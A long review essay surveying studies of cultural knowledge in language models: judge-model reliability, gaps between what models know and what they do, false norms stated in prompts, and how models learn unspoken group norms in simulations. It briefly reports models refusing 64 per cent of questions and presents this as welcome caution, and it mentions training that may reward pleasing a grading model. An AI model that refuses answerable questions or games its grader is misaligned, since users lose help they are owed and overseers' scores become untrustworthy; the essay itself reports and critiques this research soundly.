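Explanations take a long time to grade, so most of these studies used another model as the judge. Researchers usually check a sample by hand. GPT-4 agreed with human judgments on 94 per cent of 50 taarof replies. On *CURE*'s measures, GPT-5's scores for 400 answers correlated with those of three trained annotators at 0.72 to 0.81. But GPT-5 and the annotators disagreed strongly on 78 of the 400. Many of these disagreements involved the cases where understanding what a practice means matters most: fine distinctions between subgroups, or conflicts between norms in which the judge missed an unstated priority.

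Uzor and colleagues found a much larger problem when they compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's grades with their linguist's on 1,238 answers about Igbo culture. The two agreed closely on the quality of the language, with a weighted kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was below 0.12 for whether the explanations were true to the culture, and the model consistently gave higher grades. The model had explained only 26 per cent of the customs correctly itself, so it may not have recognised the mistakes. The linguist may also have been unusually strict, and no other person graded the answers as a check.

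GPT-4 graded the taarof answers against expected answers, which takes less cultural knowledge than grading without them. But a judge that relies on an answer key tends to mark down true explanations that the key omits. GPT-4 also wrote many of the replies that Sadr and colleagues used to train Llama 3, so some of the model's improvement may have come from learning to write replies that GPT-4 scores highly. If Iranians graded the trained model's replies without knowing which model wrote each one, their grades would show how much of the improvement was real.

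## Whether models act on the cultural knowledge they have

GPT-4o handled taarof much better in Persian than in English, so a model can have cultural knowledge that it doesn't use. Such lapses matter because users seldom test a chatbot on etiquette. More often they ask for a speech or a gift idea without mentioning any custom.

People also sometimes fail to use cultural knowledge they have. Most pumpkins in Japan are green, and Japanese people learning English often answer "green" when asked what colour a pumpkin is. If the question is about America, they correctly answer "orange". *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse error in GPT-4o, which answered "orange" when asked in Japanese, and "green" only when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The learners' mistake doesn't show that they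 don't know what American pumpkins look like, and a model's lapse doesn't show ignorance either.

### Naming a country and using its language

Veselovsky and colleagues gave seven models from 2024 questions with two possible answers, one American and one local. For example, a model had to say whether George or Sergey was a common name "here". In the explicit version, the question was in English and began with a statement such as "I live in Turkey". In the implicit version, the question was in the local language, such as Turkish, and named no country. Most models chose the local answer less often in the implicit version, usually by more than 10 percentage points. The largest difference was 68 points, for the small model Aya 8B in Bengali. Larger models had smaller differences, such as 22 points for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, compared with 35 points for the 9-billion one.

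Adding a single word before the question, such as the name of a local dish, currency, city or object, sharply reduced the gap in every model and language, and often closed most of it. The models therefore had much of the knowledge, but the language of the question was too weak a cue for them to use it.

Models perhaps should not be expected to infer a writer's culture from language alone. Someone who writes in French may live in Senegal or Quebec, and a model cannot answer a question about names "here" without knowing where the writer is. GPT-4o declined to answer 64 per cent of the questions about cities when they came without cultural context. The analysis includes these refusals, so GPT-4o's score partly reflects a caution that many users would want.

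With taarof, by contrast, the word "Iran" made almost no difference in the larger models, while prompting in Persian made a large difference. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It analyzes about 80 models in 13 places and separates a model's command of a language from its access to local knowledge in that language. In nearly all settings, the local language gave better access to local knowledge, but the models' weaker command of that language often hid the advantage. A test in one language can therefore miss much of what a model knows.

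Naming the country also has drawbacks. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 stories for each of 24 prompts. When the prompt named the country, the stories were slightly more alike and, according to another model that compared them, more stereotyped.

The researchers then tried to get local answers by changing the model's internal state, the numbers it computes as it reads. They averaged its state over questions that began "I live in Turkey", subtracted the average for the same questions without that sentence, and added the difference to its state while it answered a question that named no country. On questions about cities, this raised the share of local answers from 43 per cent to between 67 and 80 per cent, depending on which questions they used to calculate the difference. Naming the country raised it to 100 per cent. A difference calculated only from questions about personal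 names also worked for cities, so the models seem to have a fairly general way of adapting answers to a place, but the language of a question often fails to trigger it.

### The right country and the wrong units

Names and pumpkins are matters of fact, and it is debatable when a user wants the local answer. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) uses units of measurement because they are standard within a country. Its test, CAPRI, has 4,992 conversations with imaginary users from ten countries. During a conversation, the user may mention buying a thermometer from Fnac.com, a French shop, or give a phone number in the French format. At the end, the user asks about a picture, for example what temperature the thermometer shows.

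In separate tasks, the researchers asked the models to name the user's country and to answer his question with a number and a unit. After one clue, the best model in each family named the right country about 80 per cent of the time, and after two clues it was almost always right. The share of answers in the right unit started at 30 to 60 per cent without clues and rose much more slowly. Even when the user stated where he was from, a gap between the two tasks remained, though it was smaller in every model except Llama.

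The models failed to adapt even though the prompt told them to suit the answer to the user's background. When it also told them to work out that background first, the models used the right unit at least as often as they had named the right country. Reasoning without this instruction helped too, but less. The failure therefore seems fairly easy to fix, at least in larger models. All the models in the study were small or, like Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, built for speed.

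People didn't do the task perfectly either. When people who had lived in the countries played the part of the chatbot, they used the expected unit in over 85 per cent of conversations with users from their own country. With American users, whom the researchers mixed in as a check, they averaged over 75 per cent.

A model can also score well without using clues about the user's culture. Without clues, models tended to use metric units, which suit most of the ten countries, so a model can give a French user the temperature in Celsius without using any evidence that he is French. Prices are a better test because each country has its own currency, and without clues Gemini gave every price in dollars. Several models also guessed that the user was American, even though they tended to use metric units, so a model's defaults can mix conventions from different countries.

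Units of measurement are arbitrary, so there is little for a model to understand about why the French use Celsius. CAPRI therefore shows that a model can fail to act on a convention even when the convention has no deeper reason behind it.

### Taboos in ordinary requests

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, report a similar gap for norms. They collected 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. One is giving a green hat to a Chinese man, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. They asked models directly whether one may give such a present, and also wrote harmless-looking requests that would lead a careless assistant to help break the taboo, such as asking for a cheerful note to go with the hat.

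Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, correctly answered 71 per cent of the direct questions in English. But 87 per cent of its replies to the disguised requests were offensive or harmful, as graded by GPT-4o. The older GPT-4o mini answered 76 per cent of the direct questions correctly, and 71 per cent of its replies to the disguised requests were graded offensive or harmful.

He and colleagues also calculate that GPT-4o mini recognised 68 per cent of the taboos but failed to respect them, and recognised and respected another 27 per cent. These figures imply that it knew 95 per cent of the taboos, but it answered only 76 per cent of the direct questions correctly. Each taboo had more than three yes-or-no questions on average, so the researchers may have credited the model with knowing some taboos after a lucky guess. Some of its apparent failures to use its knowledge may therefore be cases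 where it didn't know the taboo.

The models tended to be more careful with cultures further from the language of the prompt. For GPT-4o mini prompted in English, the correlation between cultural distance and bad replies was −0.47. People similarly followed norms more strictly in scenarios set in distant countries than in their own.

### Nine thousand scenarios with different hints

The studies so far compare a model's knowledge in one task with its behaviour in another, so differences between the tasks can look like failures to use knowledge. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, use the same scenarios throughout and vary the information that comes with them. Their test, CultureLens, has 9,261 scenarios based on the Cultural Atlas entries for 75 countries. In one, a guest hands a wrapped present to the host of a birthday party, and the question is what the host should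 do with it. The prompt can add any of the following:

- **The country.** The party takes place in Indonesia.
- **The true norm.** People there don't open gifts immediately.
- **A false norm.** People there open gifts immediately.
- **A value behind the norm.** This is available for 3,495 scenarios. In one about criticising a colleague's plan in Thailand, the value is that one should avoid harming or offending others.

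Three open models answered each question twice, once by choosing between two actions and once by writing advice freely. Two other models judged whether the free advice matched the documented norm, without seeing what the prompt had told the first model. They agreed with human judges on about 86 per cent of annotations. In the table, each cell gives the percentage of correct choices first and the percentage of matching free answers second:

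| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 / 44 | 78 / 40 | 76 / 52 |
| Country | 76 / 58 | 84 / 63 | 87 / 75 |
| Value | 82 / 64 | 94 / 61 | 93 / 75 |
| Country and value | 85 / 76 | 94 / 78 | 96 / 89 |
| True norm | 86 / 76 | 98 / 77 | 95 / 82 |
| Country and true norm | 93 / 93 | 98 / 93 | 98 / 96 |
| Country and false norm | 36 / 18 | 29 / 16 | 44 / 43 |

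When told only the country, the models chose the right action from two options 76 to 87 per cent of the time but recommended it in free answers only 58 to 75 per cent of the time. Arif and colleagues conclude that models often recognise the right behaviour without producing it. However, guessing could account for much of the difference. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/2. Solving for k gives 51 per cent for Llama, 67 for Gemma and 75 for Qwen, close to the 58, 63 and 75 per cent they scored in free answers. This correction is rough because models don't guess blindly, but the gap between the two formats is still only weak evidence that they know more than they use.

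Some of the free-form answers were also more incomplete than wrong. When the researchers asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths, museums and walks. The judges wanted the answer to mention time with family, which the Cultural Atlas describes as central to Hungarians' free time. A Hungarian might still have found Gemma's answer acceptable.

### From a value to an action

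Values are one of the things people mean by the reason behind a norm, so CultureLens comes closest to testing whether models can use reasons when it gives them a value. In scenarios that have a value, adding it to a prompt that already named the country raised the share of matching free answers by 8 to 13 percentage points. With the value added, Gemma put visiting family first in the Hungarian example. When asked who should represent a company in Sudan, Llama at first listed language skills and industry expertise. After being told that authority and status matter, it recommended a senior, respected person.

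The researchers wrote the values with the norms in mind, so a value could have revealed the answer. But stating the value still added 7 to 11 points when the sentence shared no significant word with the norm, so models can do more with a value than match its wording. They may still not need to know much about the country. Anyone told that it is important not to offend people could work out that criticism should be indirect, whether or not the colleague is Thai. The models' high scores when given a value but no country, at least in the forced choice, fit this explanation.

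Models were also more likely to accept a true norm when the prompt named the country. When the norm contradicted what they would otherwise have advised, they followed it in 61 to 67 per cent of scenarios from outside the English-speaking countries without the country's name, and in 88 to 92 per cent with it. For example, Gemma rejected as false the statement that people point at things with their chin, but accepted it once the prompt mentioned Samoa.

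Gemma's initial response reflects its default culture. When the prompt named no country, all three models' free-form answers matched the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to 7 to 9 points. Eriksson and colleagues found an American default in leading models, and a similar default appears inside these three. Naming the United States changed each model's internal state less than naming any other country tested.

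### When the prompt is wrong

The false norms had the largest effect. When the prompt included one, the share of free-form answers that matched the documented norm was 32 to 47 percentage points lower than when it gave only the country, and all three models did worse than with no information at all. For instance, Llama correctly answered that declining a second helping is polite in Sweden when given only the country. When the prompt stated that declining is impolite there, Llama repeated this as a Swedish custom.

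It is debatable how serious this mistake is. A user who describes how people around her behave may know something that is missing from the Cultural Atlas, and a prompt can set up an imaginary situation. Qwen often seemed to treat the false norm that way. In 12 of the 15 Qwen answers that the researchers examined closely, it attributed the norm to the prompt, sometimes adding that the usual practice was different. Llama more often presented the false norm as a fact about the country, which is harder to excuse.

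The way the prompt presented the norm mattered greatly. The table shows how often the models still gave the advice that matched the true norm:

| Presentation of the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a guide to local customs | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Without a source | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| As hearsay | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
| Followed by the user's doubt | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

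An assistant that looks up customs on the web could therefore repeat an error from a travel site even if it would have given the right advice from memory. The last row is also evidence that the models often had the right answer available. But the user's doubt may have helped them guess it, since a user who doubts that hosts open presents at once is hinting that they wait. Qwen's 91 per cent is well above the 75 per cent it scored across the benchmark when given only the country, so it probably used the hint in some cases.

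### Predicting the answer before the model writes it

Arif and colleagues then looked inside the models to see what happens when a false norm changes the answer. A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers, which the next layer updates. The researchers used these numbers to predict whether the model would give the right advice in spite of the false norm:

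1. They took the list of numbers at the last position in the prompt, before the model had written anything.
2. For part of the scenarios, they fitted a formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so that higher totals went with right advice. Researchers call such a formula a probe.
3. They applied the probe to other scenarios and compared its predictions with what the model went on to write.

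Given a random scenario with the right advice and another with the wrong advice, the probe scored the first higher about 79 per cent of the time for Llama, 84 for Gemma and 92 for Qwen, where chance would be 50. A similar formula that used only the words of the prompt did so 65 to 68 per cent of the time. The probe worked almost as well when tested only on scenarios that the model had answered correctly from the country alone, so it wasn't simply detecting whether the model knew the norm.

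The outcome is thus largely settled before the model begins to answer. The probe result doesn't show how, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. The researchers had to interfere with the model to find causes.

### Blocking the false norm

A model uses a mechanism called attention to bring information from earlier in a text into the part it is working on. The researchers left the false norm in the prompt but blocked attention from carrying it into the answer. In Qwen, where this wasn't possible, they replaced the model's representation of the norm with an average of its representation of the scenario.

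On scenarios that the models had answered correctly when given only the country, Llama gave the right advice in 26 per cent of cases with the false norm in place and in 89 per cent once the researchers blocked it. Gemma rose from 18 to 86 per cent, and Qwen from 53 to 93. On scenarios that the models had got wrong when given only the country, most answers were still wrong after the researchers blocked the false norm. Llama rose from 7 to 14 per cent and Gemma from 7 to 26, while Qwen fell slightly.

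The false norm therefore overrides the model's knowledge without erasing it. This finding alone is not very surprising, because blocking the norm had much the same effect as deleting it from the prompt. Across all the test scenarios, the results after blocking were within 1.5 points of those from prompts that never contained the norm.

Blocking the norm in only four of Llama's 32 layers produced 73 per cent of the full effect, and blocking it in six of Gemma's 48 produced 86 per cent. Blocking it in the same number of later layers did almost nothing. Repeating the overwriting at different depths showed that the models took in true norms at the same depth as false ones. Llama and Gemma seem to accept what the prompt states about a country without comparing it much with what they have learned. All three models' internal states differed somewhat between true and false norms, but this difference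 helped predict the answer only in Qwen, which was misled least.

None of this shows whether the models represent the reason behind a norm. These experiments count a model as knowing the Indonesian norm if it advises the host to set the present aside, so a model that had learned only this rule would produce the same results as one that had also learned what opening the present would convey. To test for the reason, researchers would need to find an internal difference between models, or prompts, that associate the same rule with different reasons. They could then alter it and check whether the advice changed for an unfamiliar case, such as the ice-cream cake, but not for ordinary presents.

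### Training models to question a stated norm

If the models already have much of the knowledge, teaching them more of it may not help. Arif and colleagues fine-tuned each model on scenarios from 67 countries and tested it on eight others as well. One version learned from prompts that named only the country, with good advice as the answer. Another also learned from prompts with values, true norms and false norms, and for the false ones the model answer corrected the norm before giving advice. The table shows the percentage of matching free answers for the eight countries that were new to the models:

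| Model | Training | Country only | Country and true norm | Country and false norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 60 | 92 | 17 |
| Llama | Country prompts | 67 | 100 | 6 |
| Llama | With false norms | 68 | 86 | 86 |
| Gemma | None | 63 | 94 | 16 |
| Gemma | Country prompts | 71 | 100 | 4 |
| Gemma | With false norms | 70 | 87 | 88 |
| Qwen | None | 74 | 95 | 47 |
| Qwen | Country prompts | 77 | 100 | 18 |
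| Qwen | With false norms | 74 | 89 | 93 |

Training on country prompts improved the models' unaided advice but made them accept false norms even more readily. Adding false norms to the training largely solved this, but the models then rejected some true norms as well. The improvement carried over to new countries, so Arif and colleagues conclude that the models learned how to treat stated norms, not just facts about particular places.

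It is unclear which cues the models learned to use. After the second kind of training, Llama gave the right advice in 86 per cent of scenarios when given a false norm, but in only 68 per cent when given the country alone. This may partly be because a model that detects a false norm can infer the right answer, since the true norm is the opposite. But DeepSeek's V4 Pro model wrote both the true norms and their reversals, and the reversals may sound unnatural, so a model could have learned to spot odd statements. Researchers could check this with false norms that people have written to sound plausible and true norms that sound strange to outsiders.

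These results come from English prompts and three models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. The internal tests couldn't include companies' leading models because they require access that outsiders don't have. Qwen, the largest of the three, was misled least when the prompt gave no source for the false norm, but it lost that advantage when the prompt claimed that a guide supported the norm. Leading models were much better than small ones at judging etiquette stories, so they may also be less easily misled by false statements in a prompt.

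As a side effect, models trained with false norms also became less willing to follow a genuine request from someone in the scenario. If an Indonesian guest asks her host to open the present now, the host can make an exception and open it without seeming greedy, but a model that has learned only to apply the rule may still advise the host to put it aside.

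## Whether models can learn an unfamiliar norm from a group's reactions

Newcomers to an office or an online forum usually have to learn its norms from other people's reactions. They do something, notice that everyone has gone quiet, and have to work out what was wrong. Gillian Hadfield calls this ability normative competence. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, she and two co-authors define it as the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviour and adjust later actions. They distinguish it from normative compliance, which means following a community's norms even when nobody would punish a breach. A con artist, for example, may be very competent in this sense without being compliant.

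The definition doesn't mention reasons. A foreigner in Chengdu could learn from a few cold looks to leave presents wrapped, but never find out why people disapproved of opening them.

### Why training may not be enough

Hadfield and her co-authors argue that developers can't give a model this knowledge in advance. Norms differ between groups, keep changing, and leave gaps that communities fill case by case. An AI system therefore has to interpret the situation when it acts. In the talk *Alignment is social* (2025), Hadfield makes the same point about constitutions, the documents in which some developers set out principles for their models. Training text can also be out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) gives the example of a robot that learns from children's stories written ten or twenty years ago, which may reflect parenting norms now out of fashion.

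*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that training a model to use judgment should, in principle, prepare it better for new circumstances than training it on fixed rules. That seems right for norms whose purpose a sensible outsider could guess. But a newcomer couldn't work out by judgment alone that a particular forum expects every post to begin with a greeting. To learn arbitrary norms like this, she needs evidence from the group itself, as Collins's argument about socialisation would predict.

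### Why groups have silly rules

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) argues that arbitrary norms help to hold groups together. It calls a rule "silly" if following it gives other people no direct material benefit. Not every arbitrary rule is silly in this sense. Which side of the road people drive on is arbitrary, but keeping to that side protects other drivers.

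One example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, which they also smoke over a grill, though the smoking seems to serve no practical purpose. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine trips and used nine of them. The others mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers. An AI system that learned to make arrows by copying only the useful steps would therefore break the Awá's norms.

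Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members to show how such rules could help a group. Some members punish anyone who breaks a rule, and the others never do. When an important rule is at stake, the person it protects gains 1 point if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not, so members can expect to gain from staying in the group only if more than half of its members are punishers. Each member estimates that share as α / (α + β), where α and β are the numbers of punishers and non-punishers she has met, added to starting values that reflect her confidence in her initial estimate.

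Starting values of 30 and 20 give an estimate of 0.6, as do 1.2 and 0.8. Meeting one non-punisher barely changes the first estimate but lowers the second to 0.4, and the member may then leave a group that was worth staying in. Silly rules give her more chances to see whether people punish violations, with little at stake.

When the researchers made members unsure in this way and nine in ten interactions concerned silly rules, about 75 per cent of groups survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When punishers really were in the minority, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, as they should have. These benefits appeared only when silly rules took little effort to enforce. In groups whose members were already confident, the rules were a burden with no benefit.

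Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, found a related benefit in a simulation where agents learn by trial and error to collect berries. One kind is poisonous, but the poison takes effect so late that agents struggle to identify the cause. A taboo on that berry helped them. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, helped them learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, at least in the middle of training. The researchers had expected this because a second taboo gives agents more practice at punishing. But they also rewarded agents for punishing the right targets, which real groups may not do.

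Both simulations show that silly rules could stabilise a group, but they don't show that real silly rules persist for this reason. If they do, members would hardly ever mention this function. The Awá, for example, associate bright feathers with the world of spirits and ancestors, and a model that explained their arrows as a test of group enforcement would miss what the arrows mean to them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still think an AI system should be able to tell silly rules from important ones. Otherwise it may expect dress codes to be as similar across societies as rules against dangerous driving. In an emergency, when it can't follow every rule, it may also break important ones as readily as silly ones.

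### Learning from "No response."

In October 2026, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether language models can learn silly rules from a group. They wrote 48 norms about the form of an answer, such as including a musical note, ending with "(end)" or writing the invented word "drendal" instead of "and". The test works as follows:

1. Two background models, both GPT-5 Nano, know the norm and follow it. The newcomer, Gemma 3 4B, doesn't know it.
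2. All three answer a difficult exam question, then revise their answers over several rounds.
3. If the newcomer's last message followed the norm, the others share their reasoning, which makes its answers more accurate. If not, they reply only "No response."
4. This continues for 50 questions. At first the newcomer mostly watches the others talk, and later it mostly takes part.

In the simplest version, the newcomer had a record of its last ten discussions. It mostly failed to follow the norms, and its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30 per cent. Using a version of Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, didn't solve the problem.

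The researchers then added a module, a separate step in which a model edits the newcomer's draft before the others see it. They tried four designs:

- **Direct Edit** rewrites the draft to match the way the others write, without stating a rule.
- **Infer + Edit** first puts the norm into words, then applies it.
- **Theory of Mind** also keeps track of what the newcomer and each of the others seem to believe the norm is.
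- **Contrastive** compares messages that followed the norm with messages that met with silence.

The modules helped a good deal, but unevenly. Direct Edit did best, with average compliance of 61 per cent. Infer + Edit reached 63 per cent when it ran on Gemma 4 31B, but only 12 per cent on GPT-5 Nano and 6 per cent on Qwen3 8B. Compliance also depended on the kind of norm (some of these categories may overlap):

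| What the norm requires | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Inserting a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | 61% |
| Using a word at least a certain number of times | 42% |
| Controlling a feature of the whole answer, such as its length | 32% |
| Replacing a word with an invented one | 30% |
| Using a word an exact number of times | 17% |

Wynn and colleagues conclude that models need an explicit mechanism for learning norms, and that memory isn't enough. However, the modules also came with instructions that the newcomer lacked. Three of them included the information that there was a hidden norm to find, and the Theory of Mind prompts also included a suggestion to look for small symbols. The newcomer was instructed only to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others wouldn't engage. The simplest version therefore shows that models don't readily infer that a norm exists when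 others go silent, but not that they couldn't have found the norm if told to look. The finding is still useful, since nobody warns human newcomers either.

Some low scores may have causes other than a failure to learn. A model can know that it must write "drendal" for "and" and still write "and" by mistake in a long answer. The Contrastive module's editing prompt also banned special characters, although about a third of the norms required a symbol or an emoji.

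### Copying habits along with the norm

In the next experiment, the background models also had individual habits that the group didn't enforce. For example, the norm might be to include a lightning bolt, while one member also tended to use stars. The newcomer had enough evidence to tell the norm from the habits, because a feature missing from one member's messages can't be a norm that all members follow.

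Modules that followed the norm better also copied more habits, and many modules copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. The Theory of Mind and Contrastive modules, which take sanctions into account, copied somewhat less. In one case, the Theory of Mind module correctly identified the lightning bolt but also treated a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required.

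Wynn and colleagues then limited the newcomer's answers to 200 words and gave the background models long-winded habits that would leave little room for an answer if copied, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. The newcomer and the modules were told about the limit, so a model that had identified which behaviour mattered should not have copied these habits. But both accuracy and compliance fell steeply with nearly every module. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used in the modules, both fell by more than half.

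The researchers infer from the falls in accuracy and compliance that the models went on copying despite the penalty. That is plausible, but sonnets in the transcripts could also have caused these falls by making the norm harder to spot. Direct Edit's copying is even weaker evidence of a failure to understand, because its prompt included an instruction to make the message consistent with the patterns in the transcripts.

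### Children who copy needless actions

Children copy needless actions too, which psychologists call over-imitation. A child who sees an adult tap a box before opening it will often tap it as well, even if the tapping obviously does nothing. Wynn and colleagues cite research suggesting that children do this largely because they think the action is a norm. Children copy less when there is another explanation for the action or when copying has a downside, and the researchers think the models lack this selectiveness.

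Other studies support part of this contrast. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (2025) reports that children adjust how they imitate depending on whether they are learning a practical skill or a social convention. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, tested 94 children aged five to eight and found that over-imitation increased with age. This suggests that children don't copy only because they misunderstand how objects work, since they would then copy less as they grew up. Older children also over-imitated more after a live demonstration than after a video.

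But psychologists still disagree about why children over-imitate, or copy actions that a task doesn't require. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021) had 89 preschoolers watch someone who had earlier either wronged another person or helped the victim of a wrong. The children copied both equally at first, and preferred the helpful person only once they knew more than one way to do the task. This fits the idea that children copy first and become selective later. *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016) observed children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment, and found that both groups copied unnecessary actions almost indiscriminately.

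So people also copy blindly, at least at first, and may differ from models only in what they do next. Children also have a clue that the newcomer in the models' debates lacked. They can see that tapping doesn't help to open the box, which suggests it may be a norm. In the debates, the norm was as pointless as the habits, so the newcomer could tell them apart only by who did what and who was met with silence.

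### Stronger models in a simulated café

The newcomer in these experiments was a small model, and it could learn very little from a refusal to answer about what it had done wrong. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), which Hadfield also co-wrote, tested stronger models with clearer sanctions. The newcomer moves around a simulated café on a grid with five to nine other figures, in a community governed by one of 50 hidden norms. Some norms forbid using a door, and others set the shape of the queue or who may sit where. Whenever anyone breaks the norm, a red cross visible to everyone marks the offender.

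After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete errands using what it has learned. The researchers set up each errand so that the shortest route breaks the norm. The table shows how often newcomers completed an errand without a single violation, in the same café and in a new place such as a bank or library:

| Newcomer | Same café | New place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
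| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four small open models (range) | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when it knew the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the norm, not following it. The strongest models learned many norms from reactions alone and mostly carried them over to new places. Their results were much better than the small models' and count against the idea that language models can't learn this way at all. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, and the human figure uses only the best result for each norm, rather than the average.

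The models learned mainly from their own mistakes. The accuracy of the norms they stated improved most after they were sanctioned themselves, less after they saw others sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, once concluded that nobody may come within six squares of someone from another social group. It then saw others come that close 173 times without any of them being sanctioned, but gave up the idea only when it was sanctioned itself.

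Bayes' rule shows how much evidence it ignored. The probability of a norm n given evidence e is proportional to P(e | n) × P(n). In the café every violation gets a red cross, so if the supposed norm were real, the probability of a move that broke it going unmarked would be zero. One such unmarked move should have been enough to rule the norm out. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that learn a group's norms by this kind of inference, though they aren't language models.

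Part of the problem may be that the models had limited information. According to the study's appendix, the prompt described a model's own sanctions in words but showed other people's only as crosses in a picture. The models also had a detailed record of only the last ten steps and a few earlier ones that had led to sanctions, which is less than a person remembers after watching a café for an hour. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on that and their own violations.

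Li and colleagues also tested for over-imitation. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the other figures a harmless habit, such as pausing after every step. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight and never mistook the habit itself for the norm. On one of the other two, it inferred from the pauses that there were rules about queueing and giving way, and failed to recognize that the door was forbidden.

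This partly contradicts Wynn and colleagues, since a stronger model could usually find the norm despite an irrelevant habit. But a newcomer that paused after every step would still have passed, so the test can't show how often the model copied the habit. Strong models also still invent norms. When the researchers split the final descriptions into separate rules, 43 per cent of Claude Opus 5's rules, such as keeping out of an area that anyone could enter, had no basis in the real norm.

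Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on some norms raised its success rate on other norms of the same type only from 0 to at most 13.7 per cent. The model still learned almost nothing from watching others. A larger model might gain more from the training.

### Learning the reason from reactions

Both communities are artificial, and their members never disagree about the norm. In the café, sanctions are also public and immediate, whereas a colleague in a real office may say nothing and then leave the newcomer out of a lunch three weeks later. Real newcomers who are unsure can also quietly ask a friendly colleague, which these newcomers could not do.

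The norms also serve no purpose, by design. This prevents models from guessing them, but it leaves no reasons behind the norms for models to discover. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that people learn norms and also decide when it makes sense to follow them, because they can think about what the norms are for.

A simulated café could test this too. Suppose the newcomer sees people get a red cross for talking near a table where a baby is asleep in a pram. The parents then move the pram across the room. A newcomer that had learned only where people may not talk would still keep quiet at the first table and chat beside the pram. One that had worked out the reason would do the opposite, even though nobody had told it the norm or the reason.

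## Whether teaching reasons changes what a model learns

In the café with the sleeping baby, a newcomer would have much less to work out if a regular explained the reason for the rule. Developers can likewise train a model on examples of good behaviour together with the reasons for it, or on the examples alone. Several studies from 2026 compare the two approaches, though mostly for rules that companies set for their own models.

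### Why examples leave the rule open

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) gives a simple example from robotics. A person wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough to store toys, and teaches it by choosing the better movement from each pair of recordings. In every pair, the arm picks up a large red box in one recording and a small blue box in the other, and she always chooses the large red box. A system that learned "prefer red" would match all her choices, and would choose wrongly only when given a large blue box and a small red one.

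More examples of the same kind wouldn't help. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two rules only if one predicts it better, and "prefer red" and "prefer large" predict every such choice equally well. The system's choice in a new case then depends on which rule it favoured to begin with.

A model could be trained on thousands of conversations in which an assistant tells hosts in Chengdu to put presents aside. Those conversations would fit both a rule against looking greedy and a rule against ever opening a present in front of a guest. A sentence explaining that the reason is to avoid looking greedy could cover many exceptions that the examples leave out.

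Hwang and colleagues trained their system on people's choices, each with a short reason such as "because it picks up the large box". The system represents a movement as a list of numbers φ and the reason as another list ψ. It splits φ into a part that lies along the reason, (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ)ψ, and a remainder. Training makes the first part account for the person's choice and discourages the remainder from doing so. In tests where patterns from training, such as a link between size and colour, no longer held, the system predicted preferences up to 1.5 times as accurately as the methods it was compared with. But this training procedure forces the system to use the reason, while a language model can ignore reasons that appear in its training text.

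### Two explanations for the same cheeses

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested what language models do with such reasons. Some AI companies fine-tune a model on conversations that follow its constitution, which is also called a model spec. The researchers added a stage before the fine-tuning, in which the model trains on a large number of generated documents that discuss the spec. Their simplest experiment was about cheese:

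1. They wrote two specs with the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explained them by a liking for affordable things, the other by a liking for American ones.
2. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on documents about each spec.
3. They fine-tuned both copies on exactly the same conversations, which expressed the cheese preferences.
4. They tested the models on subjects other than cheese.

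The first model preferred affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The conversations about cheese were identical, so the difference must have come from the documents.

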